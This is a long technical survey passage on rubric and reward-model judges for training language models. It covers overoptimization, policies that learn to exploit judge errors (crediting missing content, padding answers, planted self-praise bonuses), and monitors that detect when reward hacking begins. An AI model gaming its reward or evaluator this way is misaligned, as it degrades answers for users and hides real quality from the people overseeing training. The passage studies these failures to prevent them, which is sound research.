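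### Overoptimization of reward models

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens when a policy is optimized against a reward model. Asking people to rate responses throughout training would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model, which they called the gold model, instead of human raters. The gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they trained smaller reward models on most of those labels. They then optimized a policy against a small model and scored the results with the gold model. The small model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell, a decline they called overoptimization.

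They optimized the policy in two ways, by reinforcement learning and by best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n responses and the reward model picks one. If d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the optimized policy and the original one, these formulas fit the gold scores well:

gold score with best-of-n = d(α − βd)

gold score with reinforcement learning = d(α − β log d)

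Here α describes how fast the gold score rises at first, and β describes how fast the small model's errors reduce the gain. Under best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls back to its starting value at twice that distance. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak is at d = 2, which corresponds to picking the best of about 150 responses.

Random noise alone doesn't easily explain the decline. If the small model's score were the gold score plus well-behaved independent noise, picking high-scoring outputs would partly select for high noise. The gold score would then rise more slowly than the small model's score, but it wouldn't fall. Gao and colleagues conclude that either the noise is less well behaved or another kind of error is involved.

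Larger reward models and more labels gave higher gold scores, though with fewer than about 2,000 pairs no reward model did much better than chance. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues found no explicit law for the effect of the number of labels. The common safeguard of penalizing movement away from the original policy worked no better than stopping early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings.

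The gold model only stands in for people, and its labels were perfectly consistent, so the exact curves may not hold for human raters. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall in methods that train the policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. The reinforcement learning formula also fit those results. The study used GPT-4's choices between responses as the gold standard.

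### Errors among the best responses

Some of a judge's errors do far more damage in training than others. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) starts from the ideal result of reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the original policy. That result multiplies each response's original probability by e^(score/t), where a smaller t means a weaker penalty. High-scoring responses gain so much probability that differences among low scores hardly matter.

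Their formula gives a striking result for two imaginary judges. Both give scores spread evenly from 0 to 1, and each puts half of the responses in exactly the reverse of the right order. With t = 0.05:

| Judge | Correct on random pairs | How often the trained policy beats a random response from the original one |
|---|---|---|
| Right about the best half, reverses the worst half | 75% | 95% |
| Reverses the best half, right about the worst half | 75% | 55% |

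Pairwise accuracy on ordinary responses can't tell these judges apart, yet one is an excellent training signal and the other is nearly useless.

Zhang and colleagues therefore tried to make rubrics better at separating good responses from very good ones. GPT-4.1 wrote an initial rubric for each prompt, then compared the two highest-scoring responses and revised the criteria to distinguish them. In one example, two answers correctly diagnosed a dangerous blood clot behind the eye, and both scored 18 out of 20. Among other changes, the revised rubric required the answer to recommend urgent imaging, and the scores became 25 and 22 out of 27.

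Four rounds of revision raised the rubrics' agreement with GPT-4.1's overall preferences from 40.3% to 49.2% on pairs of strong responses, and from 66.2% to 68.9% on pairs of weaker ones. Ties count as errors, so a figure below 50% isn't necessarily worse than guessing. The rubrics improved more on the strong pairs, where improvement matters according to the theory, but even the revised rubrics often failed to tell two good answers apart.

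The health experiments also included reward models, built on Llama-3.1-8B:

| Judge used in training | Wins against Qwen3-8B | HealthBench score |
|---|---|---|
| Initial rubric | 21.7% | 0.300 |
| Reward model, trained on the policy's own responses | 26.8% | 0.304 |
| Reward model, trained on those and Gemini 2.5 Pro's responses | 30.7% | 0.303 |
| Rubric revised with four pairs of strong responses | 31.4% | 0.335 |
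| The same, with responses from 16 different models | 34.4% | 0.351 |

The policy trained against the rubric written from the prompt alone won less often than the policy trained against the simplest reward model, so the advantage came from the revisions. The reward models were trained on only about 5,000 pairs per source, whereas the best open ones use millions. GPT-4.1 wrote the rubrics, labeled the reward models' pairs and picked the winners, which could favor any judge that reproduces its preferences.

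In longer training runs, policies trained on the initial rubrics, or on rubrics revised with a single pair of responses, peaked early and then declined quickly. Policies trained on rubrics revised over several rounds with varied strong responses didn't decline until late in training. Better rubrics therefore delayed overoptimization but didn't prevent it. The long runs compared rubrics only with each other, so they don't show whether a reward model would have failed sooner.

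### Worse predictions but better training

Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, compared the two kinds of judge more broadly. Their checklists are rubrics with a weight from 0 to 100 for each yes-or-no question. They prepared the training data as follows:

1. Small language models answered 130,000 requests from real users, with varying quality. A large model, Qwen2.5-72B, listed the ways a response to each request could fail and turned them into a checklist.
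2. The policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, wrote two responses to each request.
3. The 72B model rated each response on each item from 0 to 100. It did this 25 times, and the researchers averaged the ratings. Where a program could check an item, such as whether a text contains a certain word, they averaged its result with the model's.
4. They kept the 40% of pairs that differed most on at least one item, and labeled the response with the higher weighted score as the preferred one.

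The policy then learned from these pairs through direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of preferred responses relative to rejected ones. For the baselines, other judges labeled the pairs, including two reward models, Skywork-27B and ArmoRM, and the same 72B model with nearly the same prompt but no checklist. Comparison with this last baseline shows what the checklist contributed.

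In the table below, the Chat Hard and Safety columns, both from RewardBench, measure how often the judge picked the better response. The other columns measure the trained policy. FollowBench and InFoBench test whether responses meet stated constraints, while Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval compare responses on general requests.

| Judge that labeled the pairs | Chat Hard | Safety | FollowBench | InFoBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
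|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original policy) | | | 71.4 | 78.1 | 51.3 | 33.5 |
| Skywork-27B | 89.9 | 93.0 | 69.5 | 82.0 | 55.1 | 44.8 |
| ArmoRM | 76.8 | 90.5 | 70.4 | 83.5 | 50.8 | 37.6 |
| 72B model without a checklist | not tested | not tested | 70.3 | 76.1 | 51.0 | 28.8 |
| 72B model with checklists | 80.7 | 71.4 | 75.3 | 84.1 | 54.6 | 36.2 |

Skywork-27B predicted preferences much better than the checklists did. But training on its labels made the policy worse at following constraints on FollowBench, while training on the checklists' labels made it better. Viswanathan and colleagues note that other researchers have also found only a weak connection between how accurate a reward model is and how useful it is for training.

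Part of the explanation is probably that the policy learned what its judge measures. FollowBench counts a response as successful only if it meets every constraint, and a checklist lists those constraints. Skywork won by 8.6 points on AlpacaEval, which rewards responses that are better overall. The paper's title is therefore too strong. The checklists were the only judge that improved the policy on all five benchmarks in the study, but they weren't the best on every one.

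The Safety score is probably low because a checklist drawn from a harmful request measures whether the response did what the user wanted, and a proper refusal would fail it. Viswanathan and colleagues say that their method is not a substitute for safety training.

Their examples suggest another reason for the difference. When asked for a sentence with the word "dense", the policy wrote two good ones about a forest. Skywork gave them 33.1 and 8.0, while the checklist judge gave them 97.3 and 96.6. A large gap between equally good responses puts an arbitrary pair into the training data. The 72B model without a checklist had the opposite problem, giving 100 to both a correct Spanish translation and gibberish. A few examples can't show how common such scores are, but the comparison between the two versions of the 72B model is solid evidence that the checklists helped.

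The finding has limits. When the policy started from a base model without instruction training, ordinary fine-tuning on example answers scored 55.8 on FollowBench, compared with 51.7 for checklists. Checklists that the 72B model wrote from the request alone raised the score only to 72.8. The policy also wrote all the responses before training began, so it could not adapt to the judge's errors step by step, as it does under GRPO.

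The grading was also slow, taking about four days on eight H100 graphics processors, compared with about three hours for training the policy. Using five ratings per item instead of 25 cut the grading time by more than half but made the gains on FollowBench less consistent.

### A weak and a strong judge model

Under GRPO, the policy can adapt to the judge throughout training. Mahmoud and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and scientific questions, using the same rubrics with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. They checked the results with a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, none of which was used in training. On the policy's medical responses before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of verdicts and GPT-OSS-120B on 92.1%.

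Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the judge had just begun to credit and asked how many of those credits were wrong:

exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejects / weight of all newly credited criteria

For example, if the judge begins to credit a response with the drying warning (3 points) and numbered steps (2 points), and all three panel models reject the warning, the rate is 3/5, or 60%.

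| Domain | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 39%, rising to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science | 63%, rising to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

These rates can't be compared directly with the 82.9% agreement, because they cover only new credits, where errors are more common. The important result is that the rates rose. By the end of the medical run, the panel judged that nearly two thirds of what the weak judge had newly credited was not in the responses. The damage also appeared in HealthBench scores, which peaked at step 200 with the weak judge and lost a quarter of their gain by step 450. With the strong judge, the scores were still rising at the end.

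Mahmoud and colleagues then had GPT-5.4 describe the cause of each wrong credit and grouped the 53,447 descriptions. The examples here apply the three groups to the wine stain:

| Error | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The judge accepts part of a compound criterion | 36.0% | The response says to blot the stain but not to rinse it |
| The judge treats something implied as stated | 34.6% | The response says to hang the shirt up, and the judge infers a warning about the dryer |
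| The judge accepts related content | 29.4% | The response warns against ironing instead of tumble-drying |

The weak judge made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but both judges' errors fell into the three groups in nearly the same proportions, which hardly changed during training. The rubric's author could probably prevent many of the errors in the top row by splitting "blot the stain and rinse it" into two criteria. Errors in the other two groups depend more on how carefully the judge model reads.

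*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) tested whether judges still credit a criterion after the content that satisfies it is removed. The study took 1,000 responses from training, removed everything that satisfied a particular criterion, and had the judge score them again. GPT-4o-mini still credited the criterion in 82.0% of the cases where it had done so before, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. When the study removed only generic statements and kept the required content, the figures were 93.1% and 95.0%. The required content made some difference to the verdicts, but much less than it should have. In one case, the rubric required the response to ask where a heart patient lived, because checkup schedules vary by region. The response said only that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge gave it credit for asking.

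### Higher rubric scores for worse answers

A careful judge model can still reward the wrong thing if the rubric is incomplete. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare responses from the medical policy trained with the strong judge with responses from the original policy. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but the same three models preferred the original policy on 78.4% when they judged without them.

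The panel also rated both policies from 1 to 7 on several qualities without the rubrics. Training changed the average ratings as follows:

| Quality | Change |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |

In all four training runs, responses became longer and contained more claims, including more false ones, and overall quality fell. Training against the strong judge roughly halved the loss of quality in medicine and reduced it further in science. Even so, the best of the four policies won only 37.6% of comparisons with the model it started from.

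No human raters compared these responses, so the holistic verdicts could be wrong. Asking for a separate rating of conciseness may have made the panel harsher on long answers. But language models that judge without a rubric usually favor long answers, which makes their preference for the shorter ones here more believable. The decline in factual correctness is also hard to dismiss as a matter of taste.

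Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the rubrics mainly rewarded responses for including things. They had a language model classify 12,956 criteria. Those that reward a response for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a format, carried 90.2% of the weight, and those that require claims to be correct or forbid something carried 8.6%. During training, the share of criteria met rose from 27.6% to 42.5% in the first group and fell slightly in the second, from 51.6% to 49.6%.

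The explanation is plausible, because a policy can add facts and disclaimers almost without limit when little in the rubric penalizes length or error. None of the rubrics in these datasets had a negative weight. But the evidence is correlational. The researchers didn't train a policy on rubrics with a different balance, and they ran each configuration only once. The rubrics also came from a single automatically generated collection. HealthBench's rubrics, which physicians wrote, put 76.1% of their weight on including things, so the imbalance isn't unique to generated rubrics, though its size may be.

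### Changing the rubric during training

One remedy is to stop the policy from relying on any single criterion. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) ignored a random 30% or 50% of the criteria at each training step. They scored all responses to a prompt on the same remaining criteria to keep the comparison fair.

On average, dropping half the criteria halves every response's lead over the others, which leaves the ranking unchanged. But the leads become noisier, especially if they depend on one criterion. If a response leads by 4 points because of a single criterion, its lead will be either 4 or 0, which gives a standard deviation of 2. If the same lead comes from four criteria worth 1 point each, the standard deviation is only 1. A trick that satisfies one heavily weighted criterion therefore gives a less reliable reward than a broadly better answer. Yang and colleagues offer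 this explanation only as an intuition.

GPT-4o-mini was the judge in training, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about 20 times as much, graded the responses on separate benchmarks. These are Claude's scores for the largest policy, Qwen3-8B:

| Benchmark | Criteria dropped | Best score during training | Average over steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench-Hard | None | 31.2 | 28.2 |
| HealthBench-Hard | About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 |
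| ResearchQA | None | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| ResearchQA | About 50% | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. On ResearchQA, the policy lost 16.4 points from its peak with dropout, compared with 21.5 without it. Stopping training at the peak would have helped far more, even without dropout. But the scores GPT-4o-mini gave kept rising, so a developer would need the expensive judge to find the peak, and dropout is useful mainly to developers who can't afford that judge.

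The gains varied with the benchmark and the size of the policy. At a drop rate of about 50%, the smallest policy gained nothing on HealthBench-Hard but 3.4 points on ResearchQA. Dropping 60% did slightly worse than dropping none. Increasing the weight of the criteria that best separated the responses also did worse than leaving the rubric unchanged (27.0 on HealthBench-Hard), perhaps because the policy had already learned to game those criteria.

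Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If three criteria repeat one requirement and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, the requirement disappears only 12.5% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried dropping similar criteria together, and this improved the results at every policy size.

Other methods rewrite the criteria during training. When the policy's responses show that a criterion's wording is unclear, *MetaRubric* revises it, and keeps the revision only if it improves agreement with reference judgments on held-out cases. It also moves weight toward the groups of criteria that the policy fails most often, within limits that keep a minor criterion from outweighing an essential one. To avoid giving credit for missing content, the judge scores three things for each criterion, whether the response satisfies it, contains the required content and supports it with evidence,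 and uses only the lowest score. Compared with GRPO under a fixed judge, the whole system improved accuracy on PubMedQA, a set of biomedical research questions, by 6.0 to 20.4 points. The system also rewards responses from which a second model can answer factual questions, so the gain can't be attributed to the updated rubrics alone.

DR Tulu, a system for writing research reports, adds penalties for new tricks as they appear in training, according to *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026). *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faults in the rubric before training begins. Developers could combine the two approaches, since they can fix known faults before training but can't anticipate every trick.

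### Detecting reward hacking

Developers could stop a training run in time if they knew when reward hacking had begun. The start is hard to detect in ordinary training because nobody knows the true quality of each response or all of the judge's biases. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, addressed this by adding a known bias to the reward. In their test environment, CHERRL, the reward is an ordinary rubric score plus a bonus of 0.5 if the response has a certain feature, such as self-praise or a particular word. They can then track the rubric score and the bonus separately.

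The policy, Qwen3-4B, was trained with four features on each of two datasets, and it learned to exploit the bonus for the feature in six of the eight runs. Hacking began between steps 68 and 478. Within each dataset, it began earlier for features that appeared more often in good responses at the start of training. Ordinary learning probably makes such features more common, and the bonus then reinforces them. If so, a bias toward something that good answers often have, such as tidy structure, is more urgent to fix than a bias toward something they rarely have.

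Hacking could leave the policy worse than before training. The original policy scored 42.8 on HealthBench. Training without a planted bias raised the score to 47.4, while training with a bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1. The harm didn't always show up on general benchmarks. After training on the other dataset, the policy that had learned to praise itself scored higher on Arena-Hard than the one trained without the bonus.

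Wang and colleagues also built a detector, a language model agent that searches the training logs for the step at which hacking began. It has access to the prompts, responses, rubrics and total scores, but not the bonus. The better version found the onset in all six runs. Its errors totaled 120 steps, mostly from one run in which the hacking developed gradually. Simpler monitors that examined each step in isolation missed the onset in three of the six runs. Each run had only one planted bias, whereas a real judge has many.

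Mahmoud and colleagues propose a check that needs no second judge. The policy writes responses with the rubric in its prompt, and the researchers measure how much less likely those responses are without the rubric. This gap shrinks as the policy learns to satisfy the rubric without seeing it. In all four runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the panel's rubric score peaked, so a developer could use it to decide when to stop training. But the gap tracks the score under the same rubrics, so it wouldn't reveal that the rubrics leave something out.

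### Whether readable criteria made the failures easier to diagnose

Separate criteria helped researchers find out what had gone wrong. Because the judge gave a verdict on each criterion, Mahmoud and colleagues could count wrong credits, group them by cause and see which criteria the policy had improved on. Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, divided rubrics into dimensions and found that some dimensions' scores fell while the total rose, which a single score would have hidden. Gao and colleagues had only two scores to compare, which showed that the policy had gone wrong and when, but not what it was doing to earn the reward. Finding that out for a reward model takes experiments such as paired rewrites.

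Readable criteria can also make a flawed judge easier to repair. In early experiments with checklists by Viswanathan and colleagues, the policy sometimes summarized what a response would contain instead of writing the response. They then added a maximum-weight item to every checklist, requiring the response to address the request directly and without irrelevant material.

Being able to read the rubric helped much less with noticing the problem. In Mahmoud and colleagues' runs with the weak judge, the training score kept rising, as it had in Gao and colleagues' experiments, and only an outside judge revealed the decline. With the strong judge, even the panel's verdicts using the rubric suggested success until the panel judged without the rubric. The planted biases in CHERRL don't appear in any criterion, so reading the rubric wouldn't have revealed them. A detector that uses responses and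 total scores could probably monitor training against a reward model too.

Being able to read the rubric also doesn't prove that the diagnosis is right. The 90.2% figure suggests a cause, which a developer could test by shifting weight toward penalties and retraining, as Mahmoud and colleagues recommend. But listing the facts an answer should contain is much easier than listing all the ways it could mislead, and a criterion that penalizes false claims works only if the judge model can recognize them.

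## Judges that combine rubrics with learning from human ratings

A developer who wants to put more weight on penalties can choose the new weights by hand or fit them to human ratings. Every other part of a rubric judge, including the criteria, the boundaries between scores and the judge model, can also come from a person or from training. Auto-Rubric, for example, learns its criteria from preference pairs but does not train the judge model. Developers who mix the two approaches hope to get a judge that matches human ratings as well as a trained judge does and is as easy to read as a written rubric. How well this works depends on which parts they train.

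### Fitting the weights to each rater

Hashemi, Eisner and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Rubric* (first published in 2024), trained only the step that combines the answers. They wrote nine questions about conversations between a user and an IT help assistant. Eight cover particular qualities, such as naturalness, conciseness and the choice of citations. The ninth asks how satisfied the user would be, from 1 to 4. The method works as follows:

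1. The judge model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, answers each question in a separate call. The system records the probability of every allowed answer, as well as which is likeliest.
2. A small neural network takes all these probabilities and predicts how a particular rater would answer each question.
3. The network trains first on the raters' answers to all nine questions, then only on their overall satisfaction.

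The network has two hidden layers, and each has this form:

output = f((W + Wₐ) × input)

Here f is a fixed nonlinear function, W is a set of weights that all raters share, and Wₐ is specific to rater a. Two people can therefore give the same answers about citations and conciseness but differ in how much each quality affects their satisfaction.

The training data were 741 ratings that 24 professional annotators gave to 250 artificial conversations. For the test, 13 of these annotators held and rated 223 conversations of their own with the assistants.

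| Prediction of satisfaction | Root-mean-square error | Correlation with the rating |
|---|---|---|
| The same score for every conversation | 0.82 | none |
| The judge model's own answer on satisfaction | 0.90 | 0.14 |
| That answer, fitted to each rater | 0.78 | 0.21 |
| All nine answers, fitted without rater-specific weights | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| All nine answers, fitted to each rater | 0.42 | 0.35 |

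The judge model's direct answer was worse than a constant guess, and the full method roughly halved its error. But the reported errors and correlations are hard to reconcile. On the artificial conversations, the constant guess also had an error of 0.82, and the full method had an error of 0.40 and a correlation of 0.40. If both figures cover all the ratings together, the error can't be lower than 0.82 × √(1 − 0.40²), or 0.75. Perhaps the correlations are averages within each rater's conversations, in which case much of the fall in error comes from learning which raters are generous. Hashemi and colleagues' claim to explain about three quarters of the variation in ratings would then be weak evidence that the method can tell a good conversation from a bad one. The correlation of 0.35 is a safer measure of that ability.

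In another experiment, the network received the rater's own answers to the eight specific questions, and the correlation between its predictions and the rater's satisfaction rose to 0.72. The questions therefore cover most of what matters to these raters, and the main problem is that GPT-3.5 Turbo answers them badly. A newer judge model might do much better.

Fitting makes the scores harder to interpret, because the network uses all nine answers to predict each rating. GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers about conciseness had a correlation of only 0.06 with the raters' answers, and the network raised this to 0.32. But someone who sees a low conciseness score can't tell whether it came from the answer about conciseness or from an answer about citations.

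### When fitted weights change the winner

A simple weighted sum is easier to read than a network, but its fitted weights can still mislead. Take Response A without the bleach advice, which has numbered steps but no drying warning, and Response B, which has the warning but no numbering. Under the hand-written weights, B wins by 0.80 to 0.70. Now suppose a developer asks raters to score 200 other answers from 1 to 10. All of them have sound blotting advice, and there are 50 of each type:

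| Average rating | No numbered steps | Numbered steps |
|---|---|---|
| No drying warning | 4.0 | 5.5 |
| Drying warning | 5.0 | 6.5 |

Fitting the weights to these ratings by least squares gives

predicted rating = 4.0 + 1.0 × (drying warning) + 1.5 × (numbered steps)

Response A now wins by 5.5 to 5.0. The formula predicts the averages perfectly and looks as clear as the old one.

The 1.5 could mean that the raters like numbered lists. If they don't know that heat sets a stain, fitting the rubric to their ratings has added their bias to it, even though the rubric's author knew that it does.

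The weight on numbering could also reflect something no criterion covers. Suppose the raters don't care about numbering but give 2.5 points for advice on a mark that remains after rinsing, which isn't in the rubric. If 80% of the numbered answers and 20% of the others contain that advice, numbered answers will average (0.8 − 0.2) × 2.5 = 1.5 points more, and the regression will attribute the difference to numbering. Neither Response A nor Response B has the advice, so these raters would prefer B, and the fitted weights have reversed a correct ranking. A policy trained on the formula would learn to number its steps even though the raters don't care about numbering.

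A rubric's weights can be set by hand, based on what the person writing it wants, or fitted to human ratings, based on what tended to accompany high ratings. Readers can't tell from the number alone which kind of weight it is.

### Why equal weights often do nearly as well

Fitting the weights may not be worth this risk. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) compared fitted weights with equal ones on problems where people had to combine several pieces of information. The numbers below are correlations with the true outcome, and the fitted weights were tested on different cases from those used to fit them.

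| Outcome | People's own predictions | Equal weights | Fitted weights | Cases per predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychiatric diagnosis | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.46 | 78 |
| Graduate students' grades | 0.33 and 0.37 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 9 |
| Faculty ratings of students | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 37 |

Equal weights predicted better than people every time and better than fitted weights twice. According to Dawes, fitting weights becomes worthwhile at 15 to 20 cases per predictor. In the last row, the researchers fitted the weights to half the sample, or about 18 cases per predictor, which is within that range.

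Equal weights do well because moderate changes in weights barely change the ranking, which Dawes calls a flat maximum. Take two qualities, x and y, measured on the same scale. One person scores responses by x + 2y and another by 2x + y. If r is the correlation between x and y, the correlation between the two people's totals is

(4 + 5r) / (5 + 4r)

The correlation between the two people's overall scores is 0.80 when the qualities are unrelated, even though one person's ratio of weights is four times the other's. It rises to 0.93 when the correlation between the qualities is r = 0.5, and falls to 0.50 when r = −0.5.

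The weights in a rubric matter least when scores on the criteria tend to rise and fall together, which a halo effect encourages. They matter a great deal for criteria that conflict, such as completeness and conciseness.

The number of labels also limits fitting. A rubric for a single medical prompt has 7 to 20 criteria, so by Dawes's rule, fitting its weights takes 105 to 400 human ratings of responses to that one prompt. Fitting is realistic only when many responses share a rubric. Even LLM-Rubric fits each annotator's personal weights on about 31 conversations.

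Some rubrics don't meet the conditions for Dawes's result. Each predictor must push the prediction in the same direction whatever the values of the others, which isn't true for a eulogy that can be solemn or funny but not both. The predictors also need a common scale, which for yes-or-no criteria means giving rare ones more points. A fault in 8% of answers would count about 1.8 times as much as a criterion that half of them meet. That is far too little to override all the other criteria, so equal weights are a poor choice when the fault is as serious as advice that produces chlorine gas.

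Training can also remove the flat maximum, because it changes which qualities occur together in the policy's responses. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run with the strong judge, for example, the responses became more complete but much less concise. Two sets of weights that ranked the original responses almost identically could rank responses like these very differently. Equal weights are therefore riskier in a reward than in an evaluation of finished models, where they are a reasonable starting point.

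Dawes also gives a reason to combine scores with a formula. In one study he describes, doctors coded features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease and rated the overall severity. The ratings didn't predict how long patients survived, but a regression on the features the same doctors had coded did. Similarly, a rubric judge with a fixed combining rule has a model score each criterion and a formula combine the scores. Judge models may not have the same trouble combining criteria, though, since Gunjal and colleagues got their best policies when the judge model combined the criteria itself.

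### Calibrating the score boundaries

Raters who agree on which essay is better can still disagree on whether it deserves a 4 or a 5. Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*, fit these boundaries to human scores with a system called RULERS:

1. A language model turns a human rubric into a checklist with rules for evidence. The system then locks the checklist, so that every response faces the same one.
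2. The judge model marks each item as absent, partly present or clearly present, and cites evidence from the text. A program checks the citations where it can.
3. A regression fitted to 200 human-scored responses combines the results. A second step matches the spread of the scores to the spread of the human ones.

The second part of step 3 replaces each of the regression's scores with the human score at the same percentile. This can create ties but can't reverse the order of two responses. It therefore helps a company that uses a pass mark, or a benchmark that reports average scores, but not a developer who only needs to pick the better response.

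Hong and colleagues measure agreement by quadratic weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa in which a disagreement of two points counts four times as much as a disagreement of one. RULERS had the highest agreement in 14 of 16 combinations of dataset and judge model. However, the other methods in that comparison had no access to the 200 human scores. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge model, Hong and colleagues also calibrated the simplest baseline, a single overall score:

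| Dataset | Overall score | Overall score, calibrated | RULERS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argumentative essays | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.71 |
| Summaries | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| Essays by English learners | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.53 |
| Text written from structured data | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.61 |

Calibration alone accounts for a third to just over half of the gain. With 100 human scores instead of 200, the calibrated overall score did better than RULERS on summaries (0.37 against 0.34).

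The rest of the gain may not come from the locked checklist or the evidence requirement, because RULERS also gave the regression several numbers per response, while the baseline gave it one. Removing the evidence requirement lowered agreement on all four datasets, but by only 0.02 to 0.05, which is within the margin of error on each.

The evidence helps a reader by showing where to look in the response, even if it adds little to the judge's agreement with human ratings. A program can confirm that a quotation appears in the response, but not that it supports the verdict. A judge that mistakes "follow the care label" for a drying warning could quote the phrase exactly and pass the check.

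The regression is harder to interpret than the checklist because it uses the squares and products of the five scores as well as the scores themselves, for a total of 20 terms. It can also learn conventions and prejudices of the raters that are not in the rubric.

### Training a judge to use criteria

Reward models that score named qualities separately came before trained rubric judges. ArmoRM, from 2024, scores a response on qualities such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity, and a small second network sets the weight of each score based on the prompt. A developer can see that a response lost points for correctness, but the correctness score also comes from a network trained on ratings and includes no verdict that a person could check against the text.

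Four later systems use criteria written in words. *R3* (Anugraha, Tang and colleagues, 2025) trains a judge to apply any rubric the user supplies. *OpenRubrics* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) trains one model to write a rubric and another to apply it, together called Rubric-RM. Rubric-ARM adds reinforcement learning to that design. *CDRRM* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) has the rubric writer study both responses before writing the rubric.

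| System | Source of the criteria | What the developers train | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| R3 | The user | The judge | A small, filtered set of another model's reasoning |
| Rubric-RM | A rubric writer that sees only the prompt | Writer and judge, by imitation | Rubrics that a language model wrote after seeing which response was preferred |
| Rubric-ARM | A rubric writer that sees only the prompt | Writer and judge, by imitation and then reinforcement learning | Similar rubrics, then preference pairs |
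| CDRRM | A rubric writer that sees the prompt and both responses | The writer and, in one version, the judge | 3,000 pairs for each |

Rubric-ARM uses reinforcement learning to train the judge and the rubric writer in alternation. While the writer is fixed, the judge receives a reward for picking the response that people preferred and for addressing every criterion. While the judge is fixed, the writer receives a reward when its rubric leads the judge to the preferred response. In one test case, a user asks whether a thumb war is violent. Two other trained judges failed, one by choosing an answer about armed conflict and the other by reaching no decision. Rubric-ARM's rubric began with a hard rule that the response must address thumb wars, and its judge chose correctly.

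Most of the headline gains are not measured against ordinary reward models. Rubric-RM beat RM-R1, a generative reward model of similar size, by 8.4 points. Rubric-ARM then raised the average on the same tests from 70.1 to 74.8, according to *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 78.5 without either kind of training.

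*CDRRM* includes ordinary reward models in its comparison. The table gives the share of pairs in which each judge chose the right response. The hard part of RM-Bench tests whether judges favor length and style over substance.

| Judge | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RM-Bench, hard part | RMB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model INF-ORM, 70B | 95.1 | 70.9 | 44.8 | 78.3 |
| Reward model Skywork, 8B | 92.5 | 70.1 | 46.6 | 77.0 |
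| ArmoRM, 8B | 90.4 | 67.7 | 49.8 | 72.5 |
| Qwen3-8B without a rubric | 79.7 | 74.7 | not reported | 74.9 |
| Rubric-RM, 8B | not reported | 62.2 | not reported | not reported |
| R3, 8B | 88.8 | 81.4 | 71.9 | not reported |
| CDRRM, 8B, judge not trained | 90.4 | 86.1 | 81.1 | 80.8 |
| CDRRM, 8B, judge trained | 92.0 | 85.8 | 81.0 | 83.2 |

The reward models have a small lead on RewardBench, but R3 and CDRRM beat them easily on RM-Bench. Part of that advantage comes from the underlying model, since Qwen3-8B without a rubric already beat all three reward models there. Adding CDRRM's criteria raised the score by another 11.4 points, and also training the judge brought no further gain on this test. With rubrics written without comparing the two responses, the judge scored only 75.0, so the benefit came from that comparison rather than from merely having a rubric. Rubric-RM did worse than every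 reward model in the table.

The comparison leaves out Skywork-V2, which is much stronger than the older Skywork reward model, so it can't show that trained rubric judges beat the best reward models.

Results from training policies are more favorable to the combination. The experiments used the same policy and training method as Viswanathan and colleagues' study of checklists:

| Judge that labeled the pairs | IFEval | InFoBench | Arena-Hard, style-controlled | AlpacaEval, length-controlled |
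|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original policy) | 77.3 | 78.1 | 42.8 | 36.2 |
| Skywork | 76.0 | 82.0 | 50.3 | 41.5 |
| ArmoRM | 76.0 | 83.5 | 46.4 | 38.1 |
| Checklists | 78.6 | 84.1 | 48.4 | 37.1 |
| Rubric-RM | 79.5 | 83.0 | 53.1 | 41.3 |
| Rubric-ARM | 80.4 | 83.7 | 59.5 | 42.5 |

Rubric-ARM beat both reward models on all four tests, including the two that measure general quality. But the reward model and checklist scores come from the earlier study, so differences in the training data could explain some of the gap.

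### Whether the criteria explain the verdict

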